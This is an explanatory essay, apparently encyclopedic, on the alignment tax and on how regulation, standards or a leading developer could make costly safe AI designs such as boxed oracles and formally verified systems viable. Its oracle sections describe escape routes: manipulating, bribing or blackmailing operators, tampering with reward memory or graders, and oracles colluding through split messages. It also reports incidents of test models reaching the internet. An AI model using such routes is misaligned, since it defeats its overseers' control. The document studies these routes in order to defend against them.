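# Making uncompetitive safe AI designs viable through regulation, standards or a leading developer

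## What makes a safe AI design uncompetitive

Some proposed designs for advanced AI give up speed, abilities or low cost in return for safety. A boxed oracle only answers questions and has no access to networks, tools or any other way to affect the world. The developer of a fully verified system releases it only after a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety specification. Tool-only AI helps a person with a task but, unlike an AI agent, does not pursue goals or carry out a series of actions by itself. A company that adopts one of these designs while its rivals keep building conventional systems may lose customers to them or reach the market after them, in which case the design is uncompetitive.

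A company may reject a design even if it believes the design is safer. The AI researcher David Krueger said in a talk that safety is expensive and is a common good, so no developer has a sufficient incentive to pay for it (Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*). If five companies build equally risky systems and one of them switches to a safe design, that company pays the whole cost of the change, but four fifths of the danger remains.

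Companies also have different reasons for declining safe but uncompetitive designs. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris about individual safety measures inside AI companies, describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that fully shares the worries of safety advocates but has a competitor perhaps a year behind and thinks letting it catch up would be disastrous. Such a company may refuse a slow design for safety reasons, and would have reason to welcome a rule that slowed both companies. Shlegeris contrasts it with a developer that gives the risk much less weight and makes concessions only when staff, governments or the public press for them. A rule would have to constrain that developer against its wishes.

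### The alignment tax and two responses to it

Researchers call the disadvantages of a safe AI system, compared with the unsafe alternative, the alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, includes extra money, developer time and computing power, as well as lost performance. At one extreme, the tax is zero, so the safe system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the other, the safe system loses all its performance, and the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. According to the page, real cases probably fall in between.

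Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Christiano's own research takes this approach. In his essay on desiderata for AI alignment, he looks for methods that are "secure, competitive, and scalable", and he thinks most research programmes are very unlikely to produce them. The other response is to get companies or governments to pay the tax, which means accepting the extra burden and not deploying a system until it is safe. Rohin Shah, summarising Christiano's 2019 talk on the AI alignment landscape, described part of strategy and policy work as improving society's ability to pay the tax.

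Three means of getting a costly design into use belong to this response:

- A law can require the design, or a safety result that only the design achieves, from every company in a jurisdiction.
- An industry standard can commit developers to the same practice by agreement.
- A leading developer can adopt the design alone and spend part of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, on the extra work.

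How much regulation, standards or a leading developer can achieve depends on how much less efficient the safe design is. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task. He thinks there is a good chance that society can handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but that it is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He derives neither threshold from data. He therefore values research that raises safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency above research that raises them from 1% to 10%, because only the first makes the gap small enough for social measures to handle. The measures he has in mind are coordination among researchers, international restrictions on deploying unsafe AI, and a single careful project with a large lead. None of these prescribes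 a particular design, and neither do most regulatory proposals of 2026, which concern the pace of development, testing, or how capable a system may be.

### Training and performance competitiveness

A safe AI design can be uncompetitive because of how it is trained or because of what the finished system can do. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the terms "training competitiveness" and "performance competitiveness" for these two concerns in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A design is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

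Hubinger gives imitative amplification with intermittent oversight as an example of a method whose training might fail. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the pair's answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At intervals, a person assisted by an earlier version inspects the model for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. If the model is too opaque for the inspection ever to succeed, the developer never gets a system it may release, while rivals that do not inspect their models continue development.

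Hubinger's example of a design that might fail on performance is microscope AI. He thought performance competitiveness was perhaps the biggest open question about it. Developers train a model only to predict data, then study what it has learned and use that knowledge to guide human decisions. Because the model itself never acts, it would not help with tasks that need fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them costs too much. Hubinger thought microscope AI could still compete if buyers mainly wanted help with a few large decisions, such as a chief executive's. It would be of little use to a customer who wants software to write and test code through hundreds of small steps.

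### Four kinds of cost

A single figure for the alignment tax leaves out differences that matter to anyone planning a rule. Some expenses, such as building a separate AI to monitor the main one, occur only once, however many people use the system. A large company can spread such an expense over many customers, but a small one may be unable to afford it.

Some safe designs add a cost to every answer or action. The standard example is human review, and Krueger expects keeping a person involved to become very hard and very expensive. Christiano's reason is that the penalty for human involvement grows as AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour. If a machine does a task for one dollar and a person checks it for another dollar, the check doubles the price. If the machine's cost falls to ten cents, the same check makes the task eleven times as expensive as it would be without review.

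Delay uses up a lead directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, proposed an estimate in *Aligning adds time* (2017). He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success, and gave both the same ideas and computing resources. The careful project, he argued, takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project needs two years, the careful one needs three, and a developer that started a year ahead has lost its whole lead. His sources of delay include:

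- longer tests;
- extra components for monitoring;
- human approval of major steps;
- functions that programmers must build themselves because they do not let the AI improve itself freely.

Yudkowsky supports the figure with analogies, not measurements from AI projects. One analogy is NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line of code. The careless project he describes also ends in an unlimited superintelligence, so his estimate does not apply directly to a less ambitious product. Redwood Research suggests measuring the slowdown in a developer's overall progress, which works for any project. At a 20% slowdown, a year's work takes fifteen months.

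Some safe designs also cannot do certain tasks, however much the developer spends. Hubinger discusses an AI confined to science, engineering and mathematics, with no model of human beings. It might help cure major illnesses, but it could not help align the next generation of AI, because that work requires reasoning about people. Tool-only AI cannot act independently. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, says greater autonomy is likely to bring economic or political advantage, and treats that advantage as the main reason to expect people to build autonomous systems.

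One-off expenses and delays mostly threaten training competitiveness. Costs per use and missing tasks mostly threaten performance competitiveness.

### What a common rule changes

A common rule is a restriction that binds every competing developer. Suppose that two companies each sell a service for $10, and that a safe design would raise the price to $12. If only one company adopts the safe design, its customers can move to the other. If a rule requires both to adopt it, neither has a competitive reason to reject it. The safe design still costs $2 more, so customers pay the difference, the companies accept lower profits, or some customers go without. A third company that the rule doesn't cover can still charge $10.

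The four kinds of cost leave different problems behind once a rule is in force:

| Cost | Developers under the rule | Users | A developer outside the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-off expense | All pay; large companies carry it more easily | Somewhat higher prices, perhaps fewer suppliers | Saves the expense |
| Cost per use | All pay on every task | Higher prices for as long as the rule lasts | Can undercut every sale |
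| Delay | All wait | Benefits arrive later | Gains time to catch up or overtake |
| Tasks the system can never do | None can offer them | No lawful supplier at any price | Has that market to itself |

Unregulated developers matter more as the productivity gap between unsafe and safe AI widens. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would make the relative influence of unsafe investment grow 30 to 1,000 times in a decade. The range depends on whether the advantage applies to average economic growth or to returns on capital, and the upper figure corresponds to money that doubles every year. Even a very small exempt sector could then become a major force, provided its owners can reinvest what it produces. Christiano would be surprised if international coordination could block unsafe systems many times more efficient than safe ones, and he points to the difficulty of nuclear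 disarmament. If the gap is modest, he thinks action by the most efficient jurisdictions might suffice, because regulation would only have to make unsafe projects slightly harder.

A rule can also make an AI less useful than it needs to be for the safety gained. Redwood Research's essay notes that legislators who mandate specific measures must choose them in advance, favour what outsiders can verify, and contend with company lobbying. The measures they mandate may not be the ones that reduce risk most for a given loss of usefulness.

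### Whether the tax is inevitable

If developers could eliminate the competitive disadvantage of safe designs, nobody would need to make them accept it. The argument that they cannot starts with ordinary precautions. Testing beyond what helps development takes staff and computers away from the next model. Human review slows a system down. Restricting an AI's access to money and the open internet limits the damage it can do if something goes wrong, but also makes it less capable. If every serious safety proposal involves some such trade-off, having one is no reason to discard a design, and what matters is the size of the disadvantage. Yudkowsky goes further and assumes by default that strict safety demands will substantially delay any novel software.

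Recent experiments on language models give a more mixed picture. They concern methods of training, with no legal rule and no change to what the system may do in the world. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the change in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks:

Δ = (score after safety training) − (score before safety training)

When Δ is negative, the tax equals the size of the drop; otherwise there is no tax. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 77% has a tax of three percentage points.

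Researchers have measured losses in capability from making models safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this work back to Askell and colleagues in 2021 and cites a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that safety training can disturb a model's reasoning. Part of the loss may come from fine-tuning on example responses that the model did not itself produce. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that this alters the model across a whole response, although only a few words decide whether the response is safe. It reports that concentrating the changes on those words improved the balance between safety and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training material had a marginal effect on general capabilities.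 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that a loss is unavoidable.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. Test scores don't measure delay or engineering effort, so a safety measure that leaves them unchanged may still have required both. The experiments also don't restrict the model's access to networks and tools, whereas a boxed oracle lacks that access by definition. Some restrictions, however, increase commercial value or barely reduce it. Training language models to follow instructions narrowed what they would write and made them far more useful for most work. A limit on planning many years ahead might make almost no difference to today's customers.

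Other critics accept that the tax exists but object to plans that rely on every developer bearing it. Some developers will be more optimistic about the risk than others, or more desperate for the benefits, and a high tax gives them more reason to evade a rule. Christiano is sceptical of most social solutions for this reason, especially the drastic controls that a very large tax would require. The reply is that compliance also depends on enforcement. Inspectors may find it easier to enforce a burdensome restriction that they can check than a lighter one that they can't. Shlegeris has favoured AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than they can evaluate whether a model is aligned.

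## Boxed oracles and the cost of isolation

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the boxed oracle as a way to control a system more intelligent than people, because the general problem of giving such a system safe goals had proved harder than expected. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

The main difficulty is that people act on an oracle's answers, so the answers affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box but still warn that an oracle might get out by feigning benevolence, blackmailing or bribing its operators, or giving advice that eventually leads to its release. They also mention informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle often persuaded a supervisor to open the box. Games between people are weak evidence about machines,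 but they are a reason not to make safety depend on an operator's ability to resist persuasion.

If a box is the only safeguard, safety depends on the person reading the system's answers. The box limits what the system can do but doesn't determine what earns it a reward, the score it tries to maximise. Later designs change the reward or the range of possible answers so that less depends on the reader.

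### Reward only for unread answers

The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose an operator asks for a company's share price in three months. The oracle produces a number, and a random draw decides what happens next:

- Usually the session ends at once with a reward of zero. The operator switches the oracle off and only then reads the number.
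- Occasionally the system hides the number from everyone, an event called an erasure. An automatic scorer waits three months, compares the number with the real price and gives the reward.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true price and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule under which the best answer is the true average expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 80 or 120, an answer of 100 scores −400 either way, while an answer of 120 scores −800 on average.

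The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, since an answer that people read always earns zero reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes and effects. The oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world because that state no longer affects its reward. But if an answer could corrupt the automatic system that grades it, the oracle would have an incentive to manipulate that system. Operators also need the discipline not to respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the original oracle may then predict a world in which people read the replacement's answer.

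This design rules out many questions, because the scorer must be able to measure the outcome even when the oracle's answer is erased. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody still tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Feedback is also scarce and can be slow. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure, it takes 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers, and a question about the next ten years can't be scored for ten years.

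Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without a published forecast.

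An investor would call that a defect, but it suits someone who asks about future dangers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want a warning to prove false because somebody acted on it. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so users lose no real answers. Developers would then have to ensure that the system actually plans with that model.

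### A short list of permitted answers

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list that its operators have drawn up, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". Its reward depends on how the chosen answer turns out. For the question of which stock will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company achieves. With 11 companies, naming the best earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

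Under this reward, the oracle still has a motive to manipulate, because an answer that led to escape might earn more, but the list contains no such answer. The safety argument therefore depends on the list being harmless and on the reward covering one answer at a time. If the reward covered a long series of answers, the oracle could build a dangerous message from individually harmless ones.

Two oracles could do the same. Suppose operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possibilities, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. This is safe only if they can check and reward one half before asking for the other. Otherwise the pair can choose among 1,024 joint messages that nobody has vetted.

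Because operators read every answer, a prediction can also make itself true. For example, naming a stock may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. Some other questions need an expensive comparison. To reward an oracle for picking good research projects, they suggest funding both its choice and a project drawn at random and scoring the difference, so the buyer pays for two projects to get one recommendation.

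### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system, BoMAI, that allows longer answers and a conversation but also confines the reader to the box. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the session, and every remaining step earns zero reward.

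BoMAI chooses its text to maximise reward in the current session only. A plan to gain power outside could take effect only after the operator had left, when the session's rewards would already be final, so it would not increase BoMAI's reward.

Cohen and colleagues find a gap in this argument. The rewards are numbers in the computer's memory, and the system might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the memory finally holds. Tricking the operator into having the memory altered later would then raise the reward it expects. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one.

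They respond by penalising world models that use a lot of memory to predict events during a session. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight about a thousandfold. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so a severe enough penalty should eliminate the dangerous models.

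Cohen and colleagues assume this memory difference without proving it. They compared ten small simulated environments and found that programs for larger environments tended to use larger neural networks, but they claim only to have shown that the assumption is testable. They prove that, if the assumption holds, the chance of the system eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. For the period before it settles, they offer only an informal argument.

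They also call the algorithm "not remotely tractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A company could use the room and the short horizon in a practical system, but the proof would not apply to that system.

The operator's judgement also limits the quality of the work. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, so they are correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider faulty answers tolerable because an operator who discovers a fault can try again, better informed, though each attempt takes another session.

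The room itself is a one-off expense, which they judge "well within the budget of a nation or a large company". Their version puts the operator in a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. If the pressure sensors detect a leak, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up.

### What a rule would have to specify

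A law that required boxed oracles would be a design rule, and it would have to define the design in more detail than the word "oracle" does. Proposals from late 2026 do not require boxed designs. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its outline for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI self-improvement, and control of the pace of development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

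An isolation rule would have to settle at least five matters, each of which has a price:

| What the rule must settle | Uses lost | Work added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access: none, or incoming data only | Live searches, online services | Staff bring in data and updates |
| Tools: which programs may run inside the box | Testing software on real systems, operating equipment | People run programs and report the results |
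| Length of answers: a word limit or a fixed list | Reports, long programs, explanations | Operators write and vet the lists |
| Readers: trained reviewers or any customer | Instant answers, if reviewers come first | Reviewers read each answer before release |
| Use of answers: which actions need a person's decision | Automatic trading, continuous control of machines | People approve or carry out each step |

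Limits on the oracle achieve little without limits on how people use its answers. A customer could write a short program that carries out each answer on another computer and returns the result as the next question. The oracle would stay within its limits, but the oracle and the program together would be an agent. The rule would therefore have to apply to customers as well as developers.

A counterfactual oracle needs incoming data, because its scorer has to learn what really happened. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that its network connection carries nothing outwards. They would also need records of how the developer trained the system, because the arguments for the counterfactual oracle and BoMAI depend on what earns a reward, which inspecting the connection would not reveal.

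### The price of human review

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose that a rule required people to read everything a group of systems this large produced. Assume that each system writes 1,000 words an hour, day and night, and that a reviewer reads 12,000 words an hour, or 200 a minute, without a break:

- 30,000 × 1,000 = 30 million words an hour
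- 30 million ÷ 12,000 = 2,500 reviewers at any moment
- 2,500 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 10,500 staff on 40-hour weeks

These figures leave out holidays and sick leave, and they assume staff read 200 words a minute, which is too fast for checking technical work. At 50 words a minute, the company would need 42,000 staff. It would need only 105 staff to read a random 1% of the output at the original pace, but the other 99% would reach users unread.

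If a reviewer costs $36 an hour, reading adds $3 to the cost of every thousand words. Christiano thought society could probably handle a cost gap of 10%. Review would stay within that gap only if a thousand words cost at least $30 to produce.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the design. Sealed rooms with one operator each would need 30,000 operators at any moment, or 126,000 staff in total, although Cohen and colleagues allow an automatic reward-giver for simple tasks. Low-bandwidth oracles that each gave a one-word answer every hour would occupy two or three reviewers, because total output would fall from 30 million words an hour to 30,000.

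Some of this reading would happen anyway. A lawyer who asks for a draft contract reads the draft, so a rule that let the customer do the required reading would add little to the price. Mandatory review costs most where nobody would otherwise look, such as at the intermediate steps of a long computing job.

### Nominal and real isolation

In 2026 AI companies discovered that some of their test environments were less isolated than they had believed. Anthropic's *Security* news page listed three cases in July in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reported that by September the company had identified four cybersecurity tests in which its models reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap"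 on superintelligence* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outside systems.

The cases that Anthropic described are poor evidence about whether a boxed oracle would escape, because they arose in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to do far more than answer questions. They do show that isolating an environment takes more work than declaring it isolated, which takes almost none. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find the four tests in which the isolation had failed.

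If each transcript were 1,000 words long, people reading 12,000 words an hour would need about 40 million hours, or 20,000 working years, to read them all. Only software can search on that scale, and if the software is an AI model, somebody has to establish that its reports are reliable. A budget for a boxed oracle would therefore have to cover testing the boundary, searching the records and supervising contractors for as long as the system runs.

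Companies already pay to isolate models from outsiders. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to stop outsiders from stealing the models' parameters and the company's technology, but they do not limit a model to answering questions.

A boxed oracle would still incur part of this expense. Anthropic is replacing software from other suppliers with its own, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay also covers alignment and monitoring work, so the cost of isolation can't be separated out. Anthropic has a commercial reason to pay to protect its own property from theft, but much of the benefit of boxing a dangerous model would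 go to everyone else.

### Tasks that lose little in a box

Oracle designers concede some of the disadvantages. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the questions an oracle can be asked, and Cohen and colleagues describe an algorithm that nobody could run. Neither paper discusses whether a company would keep its oracle boxed while rivals sold unrestricted systems.

The case that a boxed oracle would not be competitive relies on Christiano's argument about the drawbacks of human involvement and the Cambridge handbook chapter's argument about the advantages of autonomy. Neither source compares sales of boxed and unboxed products.

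The loss varies greatly between tasks. Mathematics may lose little, because a program inside the box can check a proof the oracle has written in a formal language. A person then has to read only the theorem's statement, to confirm that it expresses the original question. If the statement takes up 50 of every 1,000 words, the number of reviewers falls from 2,500 to 125, or 525 staff. The rule would have to allow the proof checker as a tool.

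Isolation also adds little delay when acting on an answer is already slow. Cohen and colleagues imagine an operator who supplies data on cancer and receives proposals for new research. Laboratory work and clinical trials would take years, so a few days spent reading the proposals would hardly matter. A low-bandwidth oracle could even choose which of a thousand candidate compounds to test first, provided that operators had vetted the list.

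Software development is near the other extreme, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If a task needs 300 steps and a person spends two minutes running each one and typing in the result, isolation adds ten hours of labour to the task.

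## Fully verified systems and the cost of proof

Where a boxed oracle relies on its reader's judgement, a fully verified system relies on a proof checker, which nobody can flatter or bribe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs, which have three parts:

- A world model describes in mathematical terms how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
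- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is accurate.

A self-driving car, for example, must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The world model might include the assumption that the brakes slow the car by at least 8 metres per second every second. Ignoring the time the brakes take to respond, a car travelling at v metres per second then needs at most v² / (2 × 8) metres to stop, or 25 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The specification is that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds the stopping distance. The verifier has to prove that the car's controller can never break that condition.

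Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything people want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, where level 1 is ad hoc tests and level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. The family is wider than full verification because it also includes designs with an upper bound on the probability of harm where a proof isn't feasible.

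The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't prescribe any law. It does point out that quantitative assessments would let society mandate a level of safety, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given size per year, which would be a performance rule.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI consist of "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The law would require makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that their chips ran only such code. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the requirement automatically.

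They also argue that no other path guarantees control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find that way. This argument implies that a proof exists for any system that is safe, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find.

### What the proof is about

A developer can try to prove something about a neural network, the code around it, or each output it produces, and the costs of these proofs differ a good deal.

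Researchers can prove that certain neural networks meet a specification about their inputs and outputs. For the car, they might prove that the network always orders full braking when the distance sensor reads less than 25 metres. A chatbot is much harder to verify, because nobody can list the outputs that count as harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and the world. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification.

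Direct proofs can be impractical for smaller networks too. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, says that finding a closed-form proof that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable may be intractable. She considers certificates a promising alternative. Suppose that a controller at least halves the grid's deviation from its normal frequency every second. The square of the deviation then falls by at least three quarters each second, so the deviation must shrink towards zero. Engineers call such a steadily falling quantity a Lyapunov function, and it can serve as a certificate. Once it has been found, a checker only has to confirm that a single step from any state reduces it, without tracing every possible future of the grid.

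Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid the problem by replacing the network with ordinary code before deployment. A language model could write the code, or another AI could extract the algorithm from the trained network. They expect no loss of performance because they think networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned. This is a conjecture, since nobody has built such systems. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as a person, in which case the method could arrive too late.

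A less ambitious approach is to keep the network unverified and verify only the code that supervises it. In a self-driving car, the network drives while a small verified program compares the stopping distance with the distance to the obstacle, and brakes if the margin runs out. Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup of this kind in their self-driving car example. The developer can then retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as the supervising code and the brakes stay the same.

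Proofs about outputs also avoid the need to verify the network itself. The network proposes a plan along with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Checking takes little work. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line proof checker whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Finding the proof is harder and must be done for every new plan, whereas the supervising code mostly needs to be verified only once.

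### The measured cost of a verified kernel

The best cost figures come from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The developers of seL4 wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do, then a detailed prototype, then the kernel itself in C. They proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows and that the C code does only what the prototype allows. Much of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, facts that stay true through every operation, and many of them depended on one another.

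The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, but the proof completed in 2009 covered only 7,500 of them and left out the 600 lines of assembly code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long and exposed 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16.

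*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by one of the seL4 researchers, puts seL4's total cost at under $400 per line, excluding the one-off investment in tools. A comparable unverified kernel had cost a third to half as much. This difference is far larger than Christiano's 10% gap, but his figure compares the whole cost of doing a task, whereas the proof of a kernel is a one-off expense.

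The verified design sacrificed little speed. Passing a message between two programs took 224 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, although the developers had not yet verified the seL4 code behind the 224-cycle figure when they published it.

Changing the code sometimes required extensive proof work. One simple operation took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another new feature affected under 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took a person-year. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* that the team had kept its proof current for almost a decade, so upkeep is possible. But a company that replaces its AI model every few months would have to update its proof much more often.

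### From a kernel to half a million lines

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, shows how far this rate lags behind the rate at which AI writes code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it had 535,496 lines in the language Zig. He thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it in another language. In 2026 he had AI agents do it, which took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*, a press article reposted on a forum. Sumner has an interest in the result. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used one of its unreleased models for much of the work.

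At the seL4 rate, a proof for Bun would take

535,496 × (20 ÷ 8,700) ≈ 1,230 person-years.

This is an illustration from before AI could write proofs, and no estimate of what the job would cost today. It also changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Person-years for Bun |
| --- | --- |
| 20 person-years for all 8,700 lines | 1,230 |
| 20 person-years for the 7,500 lines verified | 1,430 |
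| Only the 11 person-years specific to seL4 | 680 |
| The 6 person-years its developers expected for a similar proof | 370 |
| Effort grows with the square of the program's size | 76,000 |

The last row needs explanation. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the formal statement it proves. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a later post on the same blog, concludes that ratios of proof to code are misleading. Bun is about 62 times the size of seL4. If its specification were also 62 times as long, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, verifying Bun would take about 3,800 times as much work as verifying seL4.

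The figure of 1,230 is right only if engineers can split Bun into 62 independent, kernel-sized pieces and prove each one separately. Verification researchers do try to build large proofs from small ones this way. But nobody designed Bun with proof in mind, as the seL4 team did with its kernel.

Delay would be a bigger problem than cost. A team of 200 specialists would need about six years to do 1,230 person-years of work, and the code could change many times before they finished.

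### How far AI lowers the cost

Proof is a good task to give to an AI that nobody fully trusts. The AI searches for the proof and a small, reliable program checks it, so a mistake or a trick by the AI doesn't get through. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) notes that a checker is also harder to game than a set of tests, because the code must be correct in all cases and not just the ones somebody thought to test. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public research funder in Britain.)

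The published progress is clearest in mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a library of machine-checked mathematics in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Ammann's reading list includes a November 2025 paper in *Nature* on Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning. Competition theorems are short and already precisely stated, whereas the hard part of the seL4 proof was discovering which invariants to state.

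AI has also sped up the writing of code, which means more code needs proof. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, without help, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She says the ability to verify software has not kept pace. Her thesis does not report a measured reduction in the cost of proof or settle how quickly AI will extend the method to larger systems.

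If the "small team" for Bun meant five people, the effort for a 1,230-person-year proof would have to fall 250-fold to match a manual rewrite, and much further to match an 11-day rewrite.

Even if proofs were free, the specification would still take work. The specification for seL4 took about four person-months, and at the same rate one for Bun would take about 20 person-years. AI can draft specifications, but people have to confirm that a draft matches what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of this step, with AI assistance. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specification and its assumptions as proofs become routine.

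Her programme, Safeguarded AI, is meant to make all this cheaper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. The 2024 plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then the director, explained that he had stopped the programme's work on specialised AI models because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof, which it intends to publish for anyone to use.

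ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the links that connect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. By August 2026 ARIA was taking applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund a few projects.

Dalrymple's reason for the change of plan suggests that proofs will take much less labour, which would help bring verified AI into use. But Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and without a rule requiring them, a developer can skip the proof.

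### The world model and the meaning of harm

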